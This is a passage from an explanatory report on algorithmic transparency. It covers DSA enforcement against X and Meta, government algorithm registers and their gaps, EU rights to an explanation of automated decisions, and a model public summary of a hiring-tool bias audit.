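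The Commission based its decision to fine X €120 million on X's answers to its questions, independent studies, interviews with experts and its own tests, according to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). Civil society groups also supplied several packages of evidence, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. Some of the tests were simple, and an auditor could have run these two. In the first, the Commission requested reports from X's library of advertisements and found that each took three minutes and 20 seconds, even when the report was empty, because the search tool always made 100 checks, two seconds apart. In the second, a French study that the Commission's own research later supported, only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users were in the library.

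On 30 November 2026, Meta accepted binding commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The commitments concern some of the duties on which Facebook's first auditor had given no conclusion.

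Three days later, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, a finding Meta can contest. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes this risk as largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. The yearly audits began during that time and evidently did not lead Meta to fix the problem. The Commission lists public evidence, Meta's answers and complaints from three national regulators among its sources, but not the audits, though it may still have used them.

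Facebook's auditor had seen no problem with the feed without profiling, but the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued over it, and a Dutch court required Meta to introduce a new interface in the Netherlands. Fabbri reports that Meta gave the court no technical justification for the old design at the first hearing, and on appeal withdrew its objections to changing it.

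## Showing the public how decisions are made

Bits of Freedom could take Meta to court because anyone with a Facebook account can see how the feed behaves. A rejected job applicant sees only an email, and even an excellent audit of the hiring tool won't help that applicant if the employer keeps the audit private or posts it where nobody will look.

### Three audiences

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, defines algorithmic transparency as being open about how tools support decisions, which includes giving information in a "complete, open, understandable, easily-accessible, and free format". One document can hardly meet all these criteria for everyone, because most applicants could not understand a complete description of a scoring model, and a summary they could understand would leave out details that researchers need. It is easier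 to write for three audiences separately and test whether each can find, understand and use the result.

| Audience | What it needs | Find | Understand | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person affected | The reason for the decision and a way to contest it | The rejection email links to both | The applicant can say what would have changed the result | Someone with the power to reverse the decision replies within ten working days |
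| The public | Which systems exist, what they do and how well they perform | A search for the agency's name and "algorithm" leads to the entry | A reader with no technical training can say whom the system affects and how often it is wrong | The reader can complain to a named office and get an answer |
| Researchers | Data they can analyse again | Each year's report has its own permanent address | Every column has a definition | They can recalculate the published ratios from the counts |

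The publisher should try these tests on people who had no part in the audit. For example, it could give 20 recent applicants the email and five minutes each to find the reason and the contact. Even if all 20 succeed, up to 14% of applicants might fail, by the formula used for replayed decisions. But the test would quickly reveal a page that nobody can find.

Many of New York's hiring audits would do badly on the first test because they are hard to find. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the Cornell students found them in 2023 in page footers, lists of common questions, drop-down menus and downloadable PDFs. The students found the search frustrating even though they knew what they were looking for, and an applicant who has never heard of a bias audit would probably find it harder.

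Some of the data that researchers want is too sensitive to publish, but Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives them another way to get it from the largest platforms. Counts by group are rarely too sensitive to publish, unless a group is so small that its count identifies someone.

### Registers of government systems

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithmic systems that an organisation or government uses. Several governments now publish one.

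| Register | Size | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 125 records by April 2026 | Many bodies outside central government; tools that departments withhold |
| Netherlands | In 2024, only 5% of the AI systems that state auditors had counted | Most AI systems at that time |
| New York City | 86 tools from 19 agencies for 2025 | No complete inventory to compare it with |
| New York State | 19 programs from 13 of about 100 agencies for 2025 | Facial recognition at the motor vehicles department; everything the State Police use |

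Britain's register of algorithmic tools suggests that a voluntary scheme achieves little. The government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool, in November 2021. By spring 2024 the register held about six records. The government then made records compulsory for central departments. It added 53 records in the next 12 months, according to its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

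*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that the government met its end-of-2025 target of publishing a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments, and the government only encourages local bodies to take part.

The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022 without a legal duty to publish in it. Of the 433 AI systems that the Netherlands Court of Audit counted in 2024, about 22 were in the register. Excluding experimental systems, which may not belong there, the register still covered at most about 8%. But the Dutch template has fields for the legal basis for using the system and any impact assessments, which are useful and missing from New York City's template.

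New York City agencies report their algorithmic tools each year under Local Law 35. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) shows the total rising from 31 in 2022 to 46, 55 and then 86 in the next three years. An agency must report any tool that uses machine learning or similar analysis and makes or assists decisions that materially affect the public. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools, including the Department of Buildings and the Department of Probation. An outsider can't tell whether they have none or read the requirement narrowly, just as with the employers that publish no hiring audit. Other agencies read it broadly enough to include Zoom's captions and Google Translate.

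Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, compared New York State's inventory with contracts and public announcements and found some gaps. The motor vehicles department has used facial recognition to detect fraud since 2010 but did not list it. Contract records show that the State Police and the state's homeland security department use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only the homeland security department listed it. Some of these gaps may be deliberate, because the state lets agencies ask to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons. The director of the state's technology office told legislators that the list was probably smaller than it should be.

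An expert Zou interviewed considers the federal inventory more successful, because agencies must work out whether each system could harm people's rights, health or safety. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the minimal federal standards.

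An auditor could use Zou's method to estimate how complete the register is by drawing 50 AI contracts at random from procurement records and looking for each in the register. If 30 are there, the register covers about 60% of such contracts, give or take 14 percentage points. This check misses tools that an agency built itself or got for free. New York City's child welfare agency lists at least five tools with no vendor, and the city's emergency managers use Microsoft Copilot for free. The auditor would have to find such tools by interviewing staff.

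### What a good entry contains

The city's child welfare agency wrote one of the better entries in the list. Its model selects investigations for an extra quality check.

| A reader needs to know | What the agency disclosed |
|---|---|
| What the tool decides | Which 3,000 or so of about 50,000 investigations a year get the extra check |
| What it predicts | A substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months |
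| What it learned from | About 815,000 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022 |
| What people do with the result | Reviewers look for gaps in the investigation, without seeing the score |
| How often it is wrong, for each group | Nothing |
| Who has checked it independently | Nothing |
| How a family can raise a concern | Nothing |

The agency tested the model on another 205,000 observations, so it should have accuracy figures, but the city's form has no field for them. The model predicts substantiated allegations, which depend on someone having reported the family, so it may partly predict who gets reported, much as the health-care algorithm predicted who had money spent on them.

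The entry for STRmix, the city's DNA software, has the same weakness. The medical examiner's office writes that it validated the software with "thousands of tests" but gives no error rates. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, the study of DNA software audits, reports that the laboratory's analysts underestimated the number of contributors to most of the five-person samples in its 2021 tests. A defendant would learn more from that error rate than from the number of tests. The police entry on facial recognition, which officers have used since 2011, doesn't include the share of suggested matches that are wrong or how often officers use the tool.

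These omissions would be easy to fix. The form could require one measure of error, broken down by group, with the date of the test and a link to the report. An agency that has never measured its tool's errors would have to write "not measured".

### The state's audit of the city

New York City's list depends on agencies reporting accurately. In October 2024, an official from the technology office told the city council that agencies certify their own compliance and that the office cannot independently verify every submission (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). The office said it would follow up if someone raised a concern about a particular tool.

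The State Comptroller had already criticised the city's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in an audit published in 2023, which covered a sample of agencies, including the police and the schools, from 2019 to 2022. On 27 August 2026 the Comptroller's office published a follow-up. Smart Cities Dive reports that, as of April, the city had carried out each of the three original recommendations only in part. It had not finished its rules for approving AI tools, checking the quality of their data, or monitoring their accuracy and bias.

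The auditors also found that the city has no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools. The technology office replied that its latest report contained a record number of tools, which is true but doesn't show that the list is complete.

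A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability could help. Laws the council passed in 2025 require it to analyse agencies' tools, assess their risks and set up a complaints process. The city was due to create the office by June 2026. Over the summer, City Hall said that work was moving ahead and that the budget had six positions for the office, but it had announced nothing further. Six people each working 230 days a year on nothing else could spend about 16 days on each of the 86 listed tools, while the audit of the invented employer's hiring tool took 45 days. The office would therefore have to concentrate on the riskiest tools. It would also have to look for unlisted ones.

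### Audit reports that disappear

As far as Gerchick and colleagues knew, the city kept no public list of private employers' hiring audits, not even an incomplete one. By their account, six researchers spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting the reports for their study. They searched careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and the websites of audit firms, where one report sometimes led them to several more. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

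Reports were hard to find, and some later disappeared. In 2024 the researchers noticed that employers and auditors were replacing old reports with new ones at the same web addresses. One report vanished before the researchers had finished checking its data, and they had to drop it from the study because they had no proper copy. Without the old report, readers cannot tell whether a tool's impact ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.86 or was 0.86 all along. The employer may have meant no harm, since replacing an outdated page is ordinary website maintenance.

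The reports also came as PDFs, slide decks and web pages, and the researchers had to copy some of the tables by hand. Several of their remedies would cost employers very little:

- Employers send every audit to the regulator, which publishes them all on one page.
- Each employer also posts its audits at a standard address that contains the name of the law and the year.
- Old reports stay online, and a new report gets a new address.
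- The figures come in a format that software can read, with the tool's version, the date of first use and the period the data cover.
- Each report names the people at the employer who are responsible for bias and explains who reviewed the results.

The central page matters most because preservation would no longer depend on the employer. The regulator could also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that anyone could detect later changes. These measures would make bad audits much easier to spot, though they would not improve them.

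Outsiders can preserve records too. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many of them as hard to find or uninformative. An independent website, APS AI Tracker, stores successive versions of the statements. Its page *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* reports that the office, which oversees privacy and freedom of information, used to say it did not use AI for any of its functions. On 23 October 2026 the office rewrote its statement to disclose several uses, and left the "last updated" date as "XXXXX". Without the stored copies, a visitor to the office's website would not know that it had previously said otherwise. An AI model writes the tracker's summaries of changes, so readers should check them against the stored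 text.

### Reasons for the person affected

A rejected applicant can't learn from a register entry why their own application failed. In the EU, two laws give people a right to ask for an explanation.

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its assessment.

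The Court ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

For the hiring tool, this rules out sending the applicant a list of model weights. It also rules out a sentence such as "our software considers many factors". An adequate explanation might read:

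> Your application scored 37, and we advanced applications that scored 40 or more. The software gave you few points for customer-service experience because your résumé shows one year. With three years and no other change, you would have scored 44. If your résumé is out of date or the software misread it, you can reply to this email and a recruiter will read your application.

The credit agency had also relied on trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. A country cannot pass a law that always puts the secret first. This procedure is sensible but slow for someone who needs a phone contract or a job.

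The regulation's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer might argue that the right doesn't apply because a recruiter made the final decision. The Court had already limited that argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

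Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on the system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and access to public benefits. If the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In hiring, the deployer is the employer, not the vendor, so the employer's contract with the vendor should entitle it to the information it needs for that explanation.

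The right in this article applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and other laws can restrict it. The article has no procedure for trade secrets, so courts may well borrow the one from the Austrian case. The Act's main rules for high-risk hiring tools do not start until December 2027, and applicants may struggle to use the right before then.

An individual explanation also can't reveal a pattern. The tool in the earlier example, which demands more experience from women, can give every rejected woman a true reason without showing her how it treated the men, so the public also needs figures by group.

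### Gaming, secrets and unread pages

Critics of disclosure argue that people will exploit what they learn. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lists this as a reason to withhold information, along with harm to law enforcement and to commercial interests. The concern is justified for some details. If a benefits agency announced that it never checks claims below $5,000, dishonest claimants would keep their claims just under that amount.

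An agency that scores claims to decide which ones to check could publish the score's purpose, target and error rates without helping anyone cheat. It could show the exact threshold only to the auditor and check a few claims below it at random. Sometimes a better design can remove the incentive to cheat. New York City publishes how it matches students to schools, and economists have proved that students cannot gain under this method by misstating which schools they prefer, provided they can list as many as they like. Disclosure can also expose a rule that deserves a challenge. A job applicant who learns that a tool deducts points for employment gaps might disguise one, but might also question whether gaps are relevant to the job.

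The objection about trade secrets is strongest for a model's weights, source code and training data, which companies have spent money on and most readers could not use. It is weak for test results. New York's police department describes the training data for its facial recognition software as proprietary to the vendor, but the department could still test the software and publish the error rate. A government can make publishing results a condition of the contract. Some vendors might then raise their prices or refuse to bid, which is a real drawback, but an agency that agrees to keep error rates secret can't tell the public how often the software is wrong.

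The third objection, that nobody reads these pages, is largely true of the general public. The international Open Government Partnership reports that people may not look up the British records themselves but want specialists to scrutinise them. A page with few readers can still matter if one of them is a journalist or a defence lawyer. New York City also offers its list as a spreadsheet, through NYC OpenData's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*, which suits such readers better than a long PDF.

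That reply doesn't help applicants, who need the information when they are rejected and shouldn't have to search for it. Publishing audits also can't replace enforcement. Local Law 144 partly relied on applicants to read audits and avoid employers with biased tools, but few people who need a job can be that selective.

Publishers can also measure the wrong thing. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the British government evaluated in March 2026 how well its records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is a good target, but trust is doubtful because an honest record of a bad tool ought to reduce it.

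### A one-page summary for the hiring tool

The employer in the worked bias audit could publish the page below in addition to the tables that New York City requires. The dates, version, job and tool are invented.

> **How software screened our job applications in 2025.** We used software to score every application for customer-service jobs at our New York office. A recruiter read the applications that the software advanced, and we rejected the others without a person reading them. The software advanced 120 of 400 men (30%), 78 of 300 women (26%) and 30 of 150 applicants who did not state their sex (20%). Women advanced at 0.87 times the rate of men, which is above the minimum of 0.8 that our auditor set before seeing any figures. We had too few applicants to be sure that the software will keep meeting this limit, and its long-run result could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.10. Last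 year's true result could also have been below 0.8 if most of the advanced applicants who did not state their sex were men. We are trying to find out why applicants who did not state their sex advanced less often than others. The audit did not test whether the software picks good employees, or how it treats older or disabled applicants. The results by race and ethnicity are in the tables that follow. We chose and paid the auditor, who counted the records independently and has no other business with us. The result applies to version 3.1 of the software and lapses on 28 February 2027, or earlier if we change the software or the score that applicants need. If we rejected you, you can reply to your rejection email within 30 days to ask for the reason and for a recruiter to read your application. We will answer within ten working days, and the recruiter can reverse the decision. You can download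 the full report, the counts as a spreadsheet and all our earlier audits from this page. We do not replace or delete old reports.
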